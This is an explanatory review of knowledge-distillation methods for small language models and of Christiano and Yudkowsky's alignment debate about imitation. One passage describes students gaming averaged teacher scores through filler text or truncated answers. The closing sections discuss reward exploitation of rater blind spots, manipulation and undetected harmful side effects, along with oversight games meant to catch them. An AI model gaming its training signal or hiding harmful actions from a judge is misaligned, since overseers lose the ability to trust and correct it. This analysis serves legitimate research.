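Both students have the same architecture as the 1.7B teacher, so both can represent it. The further-trained student matched the teacher, but the base model ended 23 points below it. A limit on representation cannot explain that difference. The base model may have needed more training, or its training may have converged to a poor solution.

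Wang and colleagues emphasise instead that the strongest teacher was the worst for the base model but the best for the further-trained one. On these averages, the teachers differ by only 0.6 points for the base model and 1.0 for the further-trained one. The paper's reported scores for the base model with the strongest teacher are also inconsistent. The text describes the model as stuck near 2% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but the results table gives 9.4% for the standard method and 13.5% with limited scores.

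The further-trained student also stayed about 20 points below the 4B teacher. It may be too small to do better, but the experiment doesn't show that, because a longer run or a different starting point might have narrowed the gap.

Li, Zuo and colleagues offer a reason why distance matters. In successful runs, the overlap between the two models' 16 most probable tokens at each position rose from about 72% to over 91%, while in failed runs it hardly changed. Training on the shared tokens alone worked almost as well as the standard method. A student therefore learns mostly by reweighting tokens that are already likely under both models, and it has trouble learning a way of reasoning that it would almost never start on its own. First fine-tuning a base model on the teacher's text improved the final result, as this explanation predicts.

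Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by giving models many attempts at each problem. On-policy distillation clearly raised the success rate with up to 64 attempts, but the base model matched the distilled model when both had far more, up to 1,024. Distillation had mainly reduced the number of attempts the student needed to reach solutions it could already find.

Being close to the teacher isn't always an advantage, however. Yang and colleagues measured how well the student's and teacher's patterns of certainty matched before training, and the pairs that matched least gained the most, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across ten pairs. All of these students had already learned to reason, so perhaps none of them started too far from its teacher. If so, a useful teacher is close enough for the student to follow but different enough to teach it something, though ten pairs of mathematical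 models are weak evidence for a general rule.

### When the teacher's scores mislead

A teacher's advice can get worse on text that it would never have written. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off a student's long answers at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. In DAgger's terms, the recovery cost had become high, because even the expert could rarely reach a correct answer from there. Distillation worked best when answers were capped at 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, and it became unstable with caps of 10,000 or more. The teacher in these training runs was JustRL, so this failure does not require a large teacher.

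Wang and colleagues measured signal quality as the average score of the student's correct answers minus that of its wrong ones. For the base student and the 4B teacher, this difference stayed negative, so wrong answers scored higher on average. But scoring correct answers higher doesn't guarantee success. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that their failing 7B teacher gave a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL. They suggest that the 7B teacher's corrections at different positions may partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

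Averaging scores over an answer also lets the student raise its average without correcting the answer. Suppose a wrong argument of 100 tokens has a total score of −50, an average of −0.5 per token. If the student adds 900 tokens of filler with a score of zero, the average rises to −0.05 and the answer is still wrong. The student can also write a short, conventional opening to which the teacher assigns high probability, and then stop. Wang and colleagues observed both behaviours. In one run the answers grew to the length limit, and in another they shrank to almost nothing. Average scores rose in both runs while accuracy fell. The run with shrinking answers used the 1.7B teacher, which the student could represent.

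### Better imitation, worse answers

The teacher may also be wrong about the task. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse this case mathematically for small networks with one hidden layer. They distinguish the true output t₀, the teacher's output t and the student's output s, and define two errors:

imitation error = ½ E[(t − s)²]

true error = ½ E[(t₀ − s)²]

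Suppose the true output for an input is 0, the teacher's output is 2, and error is half the squared difference. If training moves the student's output from −1 to 1, the imitation error falls from 4.5 to 0.5, but the true error stays at 0.5. If the student then matches the teacher exactly, the imitation error falls to 0 and the true error rises to 2.

In general, the difference between the two errors is

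true error − imitation error = ½ E[(t₀ − t)²] + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)]

The first term on the right is the teacher's own error. The second depends on whether the student's deviations from the teacher correct the teacher's mistakes or add to them. If the student imitates the teacher perfectly, the second term is zero and the student's error equals the teacher's.

In Hara and Hino's model, the true output depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. They prove that making this factor stronger leaves the course of training and the imitation error unchanged but always raises the true error, and raises it faster when the true function is more complex. The first result follows almost directly from the design, since the student sees only the teacher's output, but it means that no measurement of agreement with the teacher can reveal this kind of failure.

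Li, Zuo and colleagues produced a related failure in language models by reversing their experiment. They used JustRL as the student and its earlier version, R1-Distill-1.5B, as the teacher, and the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. When they replaced the teacher with the 7B model, which scores slightly higher than JustRL, the student fell to about the same level.

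This second run resembles the skiing example. The student began with a policy almost as accurate as its teacher, and imitation replaced it with a worse one. The objective measures only resemblance to the teacher, so training had no way to preserve what already worked. Li, Zuo and colleagues infer that the 7B model and the earlier 1.5B version make nearly identical predictions on the student's text. That seems too strong. If so, R1-Distill-1.5B would already have matched the 7B teacher in the original experiment, but their predictions continued to differ throughout training.

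Hara and Hino propose using both the imitation error and the true error to diagnose a failed distillation. A low imitation error with a high true error suggests that the problem is the teacher. If both are high, they call the failure "capacity-limited". That label could be misleading for language models, because a student may fail to copy the teacher due to its starting point rather than its capacity. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B ended 23 points below a teacher with the same architecture, so a larger student would not be the obvious remedy.

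## Easier targets for language-model students

A small student may fall far short of its teacher for reasons other than its size, so researchers have tried changing the training instead of the student. Many of their methods resemble coaching, in which the early labels stay close to what the learner already does. The methods differ in what they make easier and in whether the student must eventually match the teacher's full probabilities.

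### Intermediate teachers

A teacher assistant is a model of intermediate size. The large teacher trains the assistant, which then trains the student, so the student is not trained on the large teacher's probabilities. A chain uses several assistants, each smaller than the one before. *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* left open how to choose an assistant's size automatically. According to *A Survey on Recent Teacher-student Learning Studies* (2023), longer chains produced better students but took more time and memory. The networks in these tests were small, with 2 layers in the student and 4 to 10 in the teachers.

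An assistant permanently replaces the teacher's labels, whereas the hope action eventually becomes the expert's action. An assistant may also have no advantage over other weak teachers. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's effect on the student depends only on the teacher's own loss. If that holds for assistants too, any teacher with the same loss would work as well, and a developer could skip the chain of assistants.

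More recent results support choosing a smaller teacher. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, used plain on-policy distillation to train a 0.6B-parameter Qwen3 student that initially averaged 26.2 on eight tests. Its average rose to 29.7 with an 8B teacher, 30.9 with a 4B teacher and 31.7 with a 1.7B teacher, although the 1.7B model was by far the weakest of the three. These results do not test a chain with an assistant, because the researchers did not first distil the 8B model into the 1.7B model. For a 1.7B student, the choice of teacher hardly mattered, as it averaged 43.9 with the 8B teacher and 44.0 with the 4B teacher.

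### Targets that move with the student

Chen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Sequence Prediction by Coaching*, adapted He and colleagues' coach to neural machine translation. Their coach was a second network that read both the source sentence and a human translation of it. Training alternated between the two networks. The coach minimised

β × KL(coach ‖ oracle) + (1 − β) × KL(learner ‖ coach)

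where the oracle is a distribution that favours translations sharing many phrases with the human one. The learner then moved towards the coach. Because β stays fixed, the coach approaches the oracle only as the learner does, so with a limited learner it should stop partway.

On German-to-English translation, the BLEU score rose from 28.80 to 29.50, and three values of β gave results within 0.02 of each other. The baseline model had no second stage of training, so the gain could come from the additional training or the reward for matching phrases rather than the coach.

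Shing, Misaki and colleagues (2025), in *TAID*, need no second network. They blend the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

target = softmax[(1 − t) × student's logits + t × teacher's logits]

The student minimises the forward KL divergence from this target on a fixed collection of text, so it never trains on text it generated. During training, t rises to 1, faster when the loss is falling quickly.

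The most probable token in the blend is a hope action, because maximising (1 − t) × student's logit + t × teacher's logit is the same as maximising λ × score − loss, where λ = (1 − t)/t, the score is the student's logit, and the loss is the negative of the teacher's logit. When t is 0.4, λ is 1.5, and λ falls to zero as t rises to 1.

In the earlier two-token case, the teacher gives one token 90% and the student gives it 0.01%. With t = 0.4, the target is about 1%. Once the student reaches 1%, the target rises to 13%, then to 43% and 67% as the student reaches each new target. The target keeps approaching 90% even if t stays at 0.4, because it blends in the student's own logits.

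When a student cannot match the teacher, the distribution it settles on depends on t. For small t, the gradient points in the same direction as the reverse KL gradient, and at t = 1 it is the forward KL gradient. In the example with a clever step, a plain step and a blunder, the student has to give the clever step and the blunder equal probability. It would settle at 7.5% for each with t close to zero, 28% with t = 0.5 and 35% with t = 1. Since TAID ends at t = 1, a long enough run should give the same result as ordinary forward KL. The paper does not include this calculation, but one of its measurements fits it. Students trained with forward KL gave a total probability of 40.2 × 10⁻⁷ to the tokens that the teacher ranked in the bottom fifth, compared with 39.0 × 10⁻⁷ for TAID and 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ for reverse KL.

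Shing and colleagues trained the 1.1B-parameter model TinyLlama to follow instructions and had GPT-4 grade its answers. In short runs, TAID did clearly better than the alternatives.

| Training method | Teacher: Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Teacher: Llama-2 (6.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 2.71 | 3.99 |
| Reverse KL | 3.48 | 3.92 |
| TAID, t rising at a constant rate | 3.44 | 4.18 |
| TAID, t adapting to the loss | 4.05 | 4.27 |

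The TAID paper also tested a 70M-parameter student with teachers from 410M to 6.9B parameters. With TAID, the student improved with each larger teacher, while with forward or reverse KL the results went up and down. Each run used only a billion tokens, so a method that only learned faster would also look better. When TinyLlama was trained on about 20 billion tokens with a different teacher, its average over six tests was 40.1 with TAID and 39.9 with forward KL.

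### Replacing the student's unlikely tokens

On-policy distillation can fail when the student's early answers are so poor that the teacher's probabilities on them mean little. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Speculative Knowledge Distillation*, let the teacher intervene while the student is writing:

1. The student proposes the next five tokens.
2. The teacher checks whether each one is among its own 25 most probable tokens at that position.
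3. At the first token that isn't, the teacher discards it and everything after it, and draws a replacement from its own probabilities.
4. The student continues from there.
5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position of the finished text.

The full teacher always provides the labels, and only the text changes. PLATO did the same for drones. DAgger's mixing also gives the expert some control, but at random and on a fixed schedule, whereas here the teacher's share of control depends on how often the student makes mistakes.

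The table shows results for a 2B Gemma student with a 7B teacher and 1,000 training prompts. The student started as either a general instruction-following model or a model fine-tuned on reference answers for the task. The translation task was Assamese to English. COMET is an automatic score of translation quality.

| Method | Maths, general start | Maths, fine-tuned start | COMET, general start | COMET, fine-tuned start |
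|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on reference answers | 22.5 | 22.0 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 25.3 | 28.8 | 36.1 | 74.6 |
| Speculative distillation | 29.1 | 29.2 | 75.3 | 75.0 |

The method mostly helps a student that starts badly. With a fine-tuned student, its lead over on-policy distillation in maths was 0.4 points, or about five of the 1,319 test questions. The lead was somewhat larger with a fine-tuned 0.5B Qwen student, at 1.2 points in maths and 2.3 in translation.

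DAgger's analysis requires the expert's average share of control to shrink to zero, but a teacher may never stop correcting a student that is too small. If the student keeps proposing tokens outside the teacher's top 25, the teacher keeps removing them, and the student trains on better text than it will produce by itself.

### Limiting extreme scores

Wang and colleagues keep both the teacher's labels and the student's text, and limit how strongly a single token can affect training. Clipping cuts off each token's score, z, at fixed bounds. Log-scale compression replaces z with

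sign(z) × ln(1 + |z|)

A blunder with a score of −5.9 then counts as −1.9, while a clever step with a score of 0.7 still counts as 0.5. Neither method changes a score's sign or requires extra computation.

If the student can match the teacher exactly, all scores are zero at that point with or without a limit, so the teacher remains a valid end point. If the student is too small to match the teacher, limiting the scores changes what it learns as well as how steadily it learns. In the three-step example, compressing the scores raises the student's final probability of taking the clever step and of blundering from 7.5% to about 20% each, because blunders are penalized less. This lowers the success rate from 92.5% to 80% if the plain step is also correct, but raises it from 7.5% to 20% if only the clever step is correct.

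The measured effects depend on the teacher. The student here is the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, and the scores are averages over seven mathematics tests.

| Teacher | No limit | Clipping | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| 4B | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a distant teacher's extreme scores contain both useful corrections and bias, and that clipping removes more of the bias than compression does. This explanation is still a guess, because the evidence comes from only two teachers and gaps of one or two points.

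### Stopping before the end of the answer

A teacher's scores can also become uninformative late in an answer. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that a 30B teacher still disagreed with a 1.7B student near the end of long answers, but its scores varied much less from token to token. Nearly all of them were similarly low, so they gave little indication of what the student should change.

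Their remedy is to stop supervising each answer at a cut-off point chosen for that answer. At every position, the method takes the student's four most probable tokens and computes a margin, the log of the ratio between the highest and second-highest probabilities the teacher gives them. If those probabilities are 60% and 3%, the margin is ln(60/3) = 3.0; if they are 30% and 25%, it is 0.2. The method averages the margins within each sentence, takes the logarithm of one plus that average, and compares how well the resulting sequence is described by a constant level and by a single drop after some sentence.

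The second description has two more parameters, so it wins only if it fits clearly better. For an answer of n sentences, the condition is

n × ln(squared error without a drop / squared error with a drop) > 2 ln n

With 20 sentences, allowing a drop must reduce the squared error by at least 26%. If it does, training excludes everything after the drop and gives the remaining tokens more weight to compensate. The median cut-off came 13% of the way through the answer. Tokens before the cut-off keep the full teacher's labels, so only their weights change.

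The table gives averages over five mathematics tests for three Qwen3 students. The teacher itself scores 62.2.

| Supervised part of the answer | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before distillation) | 24.9 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| Everything | 36.8 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| First 2,048 tokens | 39.3 | 52.5 | 54.7 |
| Up to the detected drop | 40.1 | 53.9 | 55.2 |

Most of the improvement for the 1.7B and 8B students comes from stopping early, rather than from choosing a cut-off for each answer. To check whether the individual cut-offs matter, Liu and colleagues shuffled them among the answers, and the 1.7B student's average fell to 38.0. However, they chose to consider four tokens because that gave the best average on these same tests. With 2, 16 or 32 tokens, the average was between 38.7 and 39.3, no better than the 39.4 from the best fixed cut-off. The 4B and 8B results are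 more convincing because they had already settled on the rule.

### Preparing the student first

Li, Zuo and colleagues keep the target fixed and move the student closer to it before on-policy distillation. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train the base version of Qwen3-1.7B on 200,000 solutions written by a 4B teacher, then ran on-policy distillation on about 30,000 new prompts. Compared with a student that skipped the fine-tuning, this student shared many more of its likely tokens with the teacher at the start of distillation, trained more smoothly, and performed better throughout. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning first raises the performance the student can ultimately reach.

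The unprepared student used the same prompts for on-policy distillation but got no other training in place of the 200,000 solutions. It therefore had much less training in total, and the experiment does not show how well it would have performed with the same amount.

In a test that came closer to giving each method the same length of training, Xu and colleagues trained students on reference answers for the first half and on the students' own text for the second. This combination usually did worse than at least one of the two methods alone. But each student had only about 1,000 examples, and the abrupt switch between the two kinds of text may itself have hurt the results. In maths with 100 examples, fine-tuning beforehand raised the score of on-policy distillation from 12.1% to 16.1% but lowered that of speculative distillation from 18.8% to 16.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting.

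The wording of the prompts can help too. Li, Zuo and colleagues changed only the instructions around each problem, to match the format used in the teacher's training, and the student did better on all three tests. Using the teacher's training problems also helped but made the student's choices much less varied, so they recommend mixing in other problems.

### Hints for both models

Yu and colleagues' own method, dual distillation, adds hints written by GPT-5.4 that divide each problem into steps without carrying them out. If only the teacher read the hints, the student would have to imitate choices that depend on something it cannot see. The method therefore gives the hints to both the teacher and a copy of the student. It then compares the probabilities the two assign to each token of an answer the student wrote without hints. A large gap should reflect a difference in ability.

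| Gap between the hinted models | Which finds the token likely | Student moves towards | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Mainly the teacher | Hinted teacher | 1 |
| Large | Mainly the student's copy | Hinted copy | 0.6 |
| Small | Both | Hinted teacher | 0.6 |
| Small | Neither | Hinted copy | 0.3 |

This changes both the labels and their weights, and the student is never trained to match the ordinary teacher. With an 8B teacher, the 1.7B student's average over eight tests rose from 39.1 to 51.4. Plain on-policy distillation reached 43.9, and the teacher itself scored 52.8. The 0.6B student now did better with larger teachers, averaging 38.1, 39.9 and 40.3 with the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models.

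Much of the improvement depends on hints from a third, much stronger model. Without them, the 1.7B student scored 63.6 on C-Eval, a test of general knowledge in Chinese, and 38.3 on LiveBench, a test with a range of tasks. Plain on-policy distillation reached 65.2 and 40.9, and dual distillation with hints reached 71.3 and 49.8. Hints that gave more information were not always better. When the hint was the final answer, the student scored 59.5 on C-Eval, slightly below its score before any distillation.

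### What the comparisons held equal

| Method | What it changes | Final target | Cost beyond plain distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher assistant | Labels | The assistant | Training each assistant |
| Learned coach | Labels | The oracle, or partway to it | A second network and more training |
| TAID | Labels | Full teacher | Almost none |
| Speculative distillation | Text | Full teacher | The teacher writes some tokens |
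| Clipping or compression | Weights | Full teacher, if the student can match it | None |
| Stopping at the drop | Weights | Full teacher, early in the answer | Analysing each answer |
| Preparation | Starting point | Full teacher | Training on 200,000 solutions |
| Dual distillation | Labels and weights | Hinted teacher or hinted copy | Hints and an extra pass through the student |

The comparisons for clipping and compression are the closest to equal compute, since both methods only transform numbers that training already produces. Comparing TAID with forward KL on the same text is similar. TAID scored higher than two methods that train on the student's own text, and ran about 2 times as fast as one and 10 times as fast as the other. Stopping at the drop saves no computation because the student still writes the whole answer first. Yu and colleagues compared dual distillation with nine other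 distillation methods on the same models, but dual distillation also had the hints.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues compared students trained with the same total compute. A student that wrote one answer to each of many problems became more accurate than one that wrote two or eight answers to each of fewer problems. A developer with fixed compute may therefore gain as much from more varied prompts as from an easier target.

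### Going further or only faster

No student can exceed the limit set by its size, because any score it reaches is within that limit. But an experiment can show whether a method beats every other way of training the same architecture. The 1.7B student offers a rough test, because three of the studies used the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B. Their starting scores for it on the 2025 AIME were similar, between 9.5% and 11.4%.

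| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Teacher | 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Dual distillation | 8B, with hints | 23.3 |
| Stopping at the drop | 30B | 31.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 32.5 |
| On-policy distillation with clipping | 4B, after reinforcement learning | 37.5 |

With dual distillation, the student scored higher than its teacher on this competition, where the teacher scored 20.2%, and on three of the other seven tests. This shows only that the teacher's score was not the student's limit. Reinforcement learning without a teacher brought the same architecture to 32.5%, slightly above the student's score after learning from a 30B model. The studies used different training problems and evaluation methods, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but the 23.3% was clearly far below the best score a model with 1.7 billion parameters can reach.

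The evidence mostly suggests that easier targets help students learn faster. TAID's advantage was large in short runs and small in the long one, and speculative distillation's advantage mostly disappeared once the Gemma student had a better start. Wang and colleagues' base model also caught up with its distilled versions when given enough attempts per problem. The prepared student is the most likely case of easier targets raising the limit on what a student can learn, but the model it was compared with had less training. The highest score in the table, 37.5%, is only a lower bound on what a model of this size could learn.

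## The alignment argument about imitating a supervisor one cannot match

Imitation also appeals in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because a system that copies a person faithfully does nothing the person wouldn't do. It won't scheme to take over the world, for example, unless the person would. In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano calls such a system a "copycat". He thinks the idea is more sensible than it first appears, but seriously flawed because real systems can't copy people exactly.

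### The argument step by step

Christiano first answers some objections he considers less serious. One is that a human operator sees things the system doesn't. He replies that the system can predict the operator's behaviour from its own sensors. He seems to dismiss this objection too quickly, given the earlier example of the nine doors. Another objection is that people may be bad at controlling a robot by hand. He suggests giving the operator an AI assistant for basic motions and training the system to imitate the two together.

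His main argument has four steps:

1. An exact copy of a person does only what the person would do, which rules out most catastrophes in a simple and robust way.
2. Most realistic systems can't copy a person exactly in any rich domain. Even a machine that is superhuman in many respects may be unable to match people in others.
3. An inexact copy must differ from the person somehow, and the training objective determines which differences count as small.
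4. Under many natural objectives, the closest available copy is worse than some behaviour that the person never shows.

The second step amounts to the claim that the expert is unrealizable. Christiano concludes that a system trained by imitation may still do things its user wouldn't do, and that we wouldn't even want a guarantee against this.

### Stacking blocks

His example is a human teaching a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds. The rest of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the human does.

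Christiano gives no scores, but they follow from his numbers if we treat the two kinds of collapse as identical.

| Measure | Robot always fails | Fails 5%, stacks slowly 95% | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and human do the same thing | 5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Reverse KL | 3.0 | infinite | infinite |
| Best judge's accuracy after one trial | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Towers built | 0% | 95% | 100% |

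Reverse KL is infinite if the robot ever does something the human never does, so the robot can keep it finite only by always failing. Forward KL is infinite for every robot, because none can build a tower in 3 seconds. If we avoid this by assigning the robot a tiny fixed probability of building the tower that quickly, minimising forward KL also makes it fail the rest of the time.

Christiano says that constant failure also makes the robot hardest to tell from the human. With a single trial, though, failing 5% of the time makes it equally hard to tell. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure related to the training of adversarial networks, is lower for constant failure (0.59 against 0.66).

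The result still holds if the slow tower has a small nonzero probability. Suppose the human stacks slowly once in a million trials. The robot with the lowest reverse KL keeps the human's ratio of slow towers to collapses, so it still fails 99.998% of the time. It would succeed more often than it fails only if slow towers were more common than collapses in the human's trials.

Imitation is meant to ensure that a robot takes only actions the human sometimes takes. A robot that always fails still meets this condition if the human sometimes makes the same mistakes. The condition doesn't limit how often the robot takes each action, so it allows the robot to turn an occasional human mistake into a habit, which isn't safe.

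In a later forum discussion, one participant suggested the Wasserstein metric, which measures how far we must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose quick and slow towers are 0.1 apart and each is 1 away from a collapse. Constant failure is then 0.95 from the human's distribution, constant slow stacking is 0.145 away, and slow stacking with 5% failures is 0.095 away, so the best imitator is now a useful robot that fails as often as the human does.

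But someone has to choose how to measure distance. If the measure is only how long each attempt lasts, and a collapse takes 2 seconds, then a quick tower differs from a collapse by 1 second and from a slow tower by 7, so the learner again does best by always failing. The same participant guessed that the real difficulty lies in tasks without a good distance measure, such as answering questions in writing, and another agreed.

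### Falling back on maximisation

Christiano thinks the most obvious response is to maximise something instead of copying the human. The system could infer the human's goal from the demonstrations and pursue it, or it could choose actions that a human rater scores highly. A rater would presumably prefer a tower built slowly to one that collapses. Christiano considers this approach sensible and the only one we really understand at the moment, but he would like to avoid some of the problems of maximisation.

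One of those problems came up in the forum discussion. If the rater has a blind spot, reinforcement learning will eventually find an action that exploits it, and the high score will reinforce that action. Christiano suggested penalising the system for moving too far from an attempted imitation. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is

new probability ∝ imitator's probability × exp(reward / β)

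Suppose a tower earns a reward of 1 and the imitator stacks slowly 1% of the time. The robot then succeeds 60% of the time with β = 0.2 and 99.6% with β = 0.1. But if the imitator never stacks slowly, the penalised robot has no slow stacking to reinforce. Christiano called such fixes tricky and thought developers would need to remove the rater's vulnerabilities anyway, because a competitive system has to search for highly rated actions when in use.

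### Meeting halfway

In Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the human changes instead. The proposal is for systems that may be able to manipulate a user while being unable to imitate one. It extends generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. The players are Hugh, a human overseer; Arthur, the AI system in training; and Eva, a second AI system that acts as judge. They repeat these steps:

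1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva guesses which result came from whom.
3. Hugh changes his method to look more like Arthur, but must still complete the task.
4. Arthur changes to look more like Hugh, without any separate information about the task.

The game ends when Eva can't tell the two apart, Hugh can't succeed while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh.

In the block-stacking task, Eva soon learns that a tower built in 3 seconds is Hugh's, so Hugh slows down to 10 seconds. Eva can now tell that a collapsed tower is Arthur's, because Hugh always completes the task, so Arthur does best by building a slow tower. This works only if Hugh's failed attempts are excluded from the game. If he included them and 5% of his slow towers collapsed, Arthur would learn to fail 5% of the time.

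Christiano claims that the procedure robustly avoids actions the user would find unacceptable while searching for a way to do the task that is within the system's abilities. Training rewards Arthur only for success in the guessing game, never for effects on the world, and Hugh does all the planning towards the goal. Because Hugh is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a judge able to recognise one could treat it as evidence that Arthur had acted. Arthur therefore has a reason to avoid catastrophes, and developers could reject any action that Eva attributes to Arthur.

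This depends on Eva, the judge, being able to tell success from failure, and on Hugh understanding what gives him away, whether from detailed feedback, a transparent model or Eva's explanations. A harmful action goes unpenalized if Eva can't distinguish it from a harmless one.

Playing every round with a human would take too much work, so in regular use Arthur's action would usually go ahead at once. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects an error, everything would pause. Hugh would study the situation and Eva's model, without seeing Arthur's action, and propose his own. Eva would then guess which action was whose, and Arthur would gain a point if she was wrong and lose one if she was right. Arthur would choose every action as if this check were going to happen.

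A companion post by Christiano, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, compares the game with a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng, which also alternates between a classifier and a learner. Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner can maximise any reward built from the given features as well as the expert can. Christiano describes a video game in which this assumption fails. The human sometimes collects a star, which the program can't learn to do, and the classifier learns the rule that whoever collects a star is human. A program that chases stars to look human may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. In Christiano's version, the human reads the rule, stops collecting stars and keeps scoring, so the classifier has to find another difference.

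The judge also has to train on more than Arthur's latest strategy, or the two may keep cycling through the same strategies. Abbeel and Ng's classifier trains against every strategy so far, much as DAgger keeps the labels from every round. Christiano also recommends multiplicative weights, the family of algorithms that includes Hedge.

### Only what both can do

Arthur can learn a task from the game only if what Christiano calls the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do it. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, each can move but their intersection can't, and Eva can tell them apart just by labeling walkers "Hugh" and crawlers "Arthur". In general, the game fails if Eva can learn to divide the successful methods into a group that Hugh can't learn to use and a group that Arthur can't.

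The intersection can therefore be much weaker than either player. Giving Hugh AI assistance could enlarge it. In the video game, for instance, a human could direct an avatar with commands such as "move to point X", which would make its paths look less distinctively human. Getting from the intersection to everything Arthur can do requires further bootstrapping, and Christiano is less certain how often that would work.

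This proposal has a lot in common with coaching, though Christiano's posts don't make the comparison. In both, the demonstrator gives up some of its own performance to be easier to imitate. But a coach adjusts one label at a time and eventually returns to the expert's actions. Hugh adapts his whole demonstration and never has to return to his original method, but he can't fail at the task just to act more like the learner.

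The difference matters for the skier who can't make the difficult turn. Coaching never recommends the easy route to a learner that already prefers the fast one. Hugh can ski both routes, so if the task is to get down without falling, the intersection includes the easy route. Arthur can learn it if the search tries it. If the task is to match the expert's cost of zero, Arthur has no successful method and the game gets stuck, so someone still has to decide that a cost of 1 is good enough.

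Meeting halfway also requires less from the expert in one respect, because Hugh only has to complete the task, while a coach needs a loss for every action. But Hugh has to learn a new way of doing the task whenever Eva finds another difference, which may be much harder than rating alternatives.

### A target that grows every round

Christiano later explained that he wrote *Against mimicry* mostly with the imitation of "amplified" agents in mind. In the 2010s he had developed an approach called iterated distillation and amplification, as *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* recounts. In its imitation-based form, it works like this:

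1. A person divides a hard question into parts and gives them to copies of the current model. Together they answer better than one copy could.
2. A new model trains to give the team's answer directly.
3. The new model replaces the old copies, and the process repeats.

The expert in each round is a team that includes the previous learner, so the expert improves whenever the learner does. Suppose the first model imitates one person and every team consists of a person and ten copies of the latest model. An exact imitator would have to do the work of 11 people after one round, 111 after two and 1,111 after three. There may be shortcuts for some of that work, and developers can use larger networks, but a network of fixed size must eventually be unable to match the team.

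Small errors can also grow from round to round. If each copy gets its part wrong 2% of the time and one wrong part spoils the answer, a team of ten copies is right 82% of the time. If a new model imitates this team perfectly, a team of ten copies of the new model would be right only 13% of the time. People who catch mistakes or ask several copies the same question would slow this decline.

The near-miss problem also arises here. For example, a team might give a full, correct solution 95% of the time and otherwise report that it couldn't solve the problem. The model can't write the full solution, but it can give the correct answer with a rough outline. Because the team never does this, a model trained with reverse KL learns to report failure every time.

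Defenders of imitation in this setting point out that we know what perfect imitation would converge to, a very large tree of people consulting one another, whereas nobody knows what a model that perfectly maximises human approval would do. But this advantage applies only at zero loss, which a model of limited capacity never reaches.

Another forum participant suggested that the team could start with simple answers, as a teacher does with a child, then make them gradually harder and back off when the model stops learning. This would be a form of meeting halfway and would have the same limit. If the team only gives answers the model can imitate, extra rounds may add little.

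### Does exact imitation take more than equal skill?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early alignment researcher, pressed Christiano on this point in a written exchange about amplification. He argued that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it would be easier to write a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shūsaku than one whose moves a scholar couldn't distinguish from his. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

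An expert can therefore be unrealizable without being more capable than the learner. Yudkowsky drew the more worrying conclusion that a system able to imitate people perfectly would need every human ability on top of its own. Such a system would already be extremely powerful, and developers would have to trust it before they could use it to build trustworthy systems.

He also asked how quickly safety declines as the copy becomes less exact, and thought the answer depended on the type of error. A copy that behaves like a decent person, only slightly less intelligent, would probably be safe, but one that only passes for human might do anything a human judge can't detect. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, as requested, while using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. The same worry applies when Eva is the judge.

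Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said his approach didn't rely on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer with some insight into the model's reasoning could detect harmful side effects, and that other techniques could find situations where the model was likely to behave badly. Imperfect copies would make many mistakes, but he aimed to ensure that being less capable didn't make them unsafe. He regarded both parts of this plan as hard, unsolved problems.

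Even so, Yudkowsky thought that trustworthy imitation could prevent many of the failures he expected. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* later listed such imitation as a possible insight on which to base a fully scalable solution.

Yudkowsky (2023) returned to the subject in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that a language model generally needs more intelligence to predict a particular person's next word than to write realistic text. Suppose a web page lists hashes, which are scrambled codes computed from texts, each followed by its original text. Anyone can produce such a pair by choosing the text first and computing the hash. A model that reads from left to right gets the hash first and would have to reverse the computation to predict the text.

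The hash normally identifies the text, so the imitator has enough information to recover the text but not enough computation. The difficulty also depends on the order of the steps, because a small program that could choose the text before writing anything could then compute its hash and imitate the page's author perfectly. Yudkowsky's other example, guessing the nonsense word someone is about to invent, is different because, if the word is truly random, a perfect imitator only has to produce such words with the right frequencies.

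Christiano replied that calling a task hard means little when the model is nowhere near perfect performance. He compared it to rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a policy that wins a third of the time has done nothing impressive. He thought it mattered more whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict human text or by reproducing the steps of human reasoning. If it does so by reproducing those steps, it can benefit from imitation long before it predicts people perfectly.

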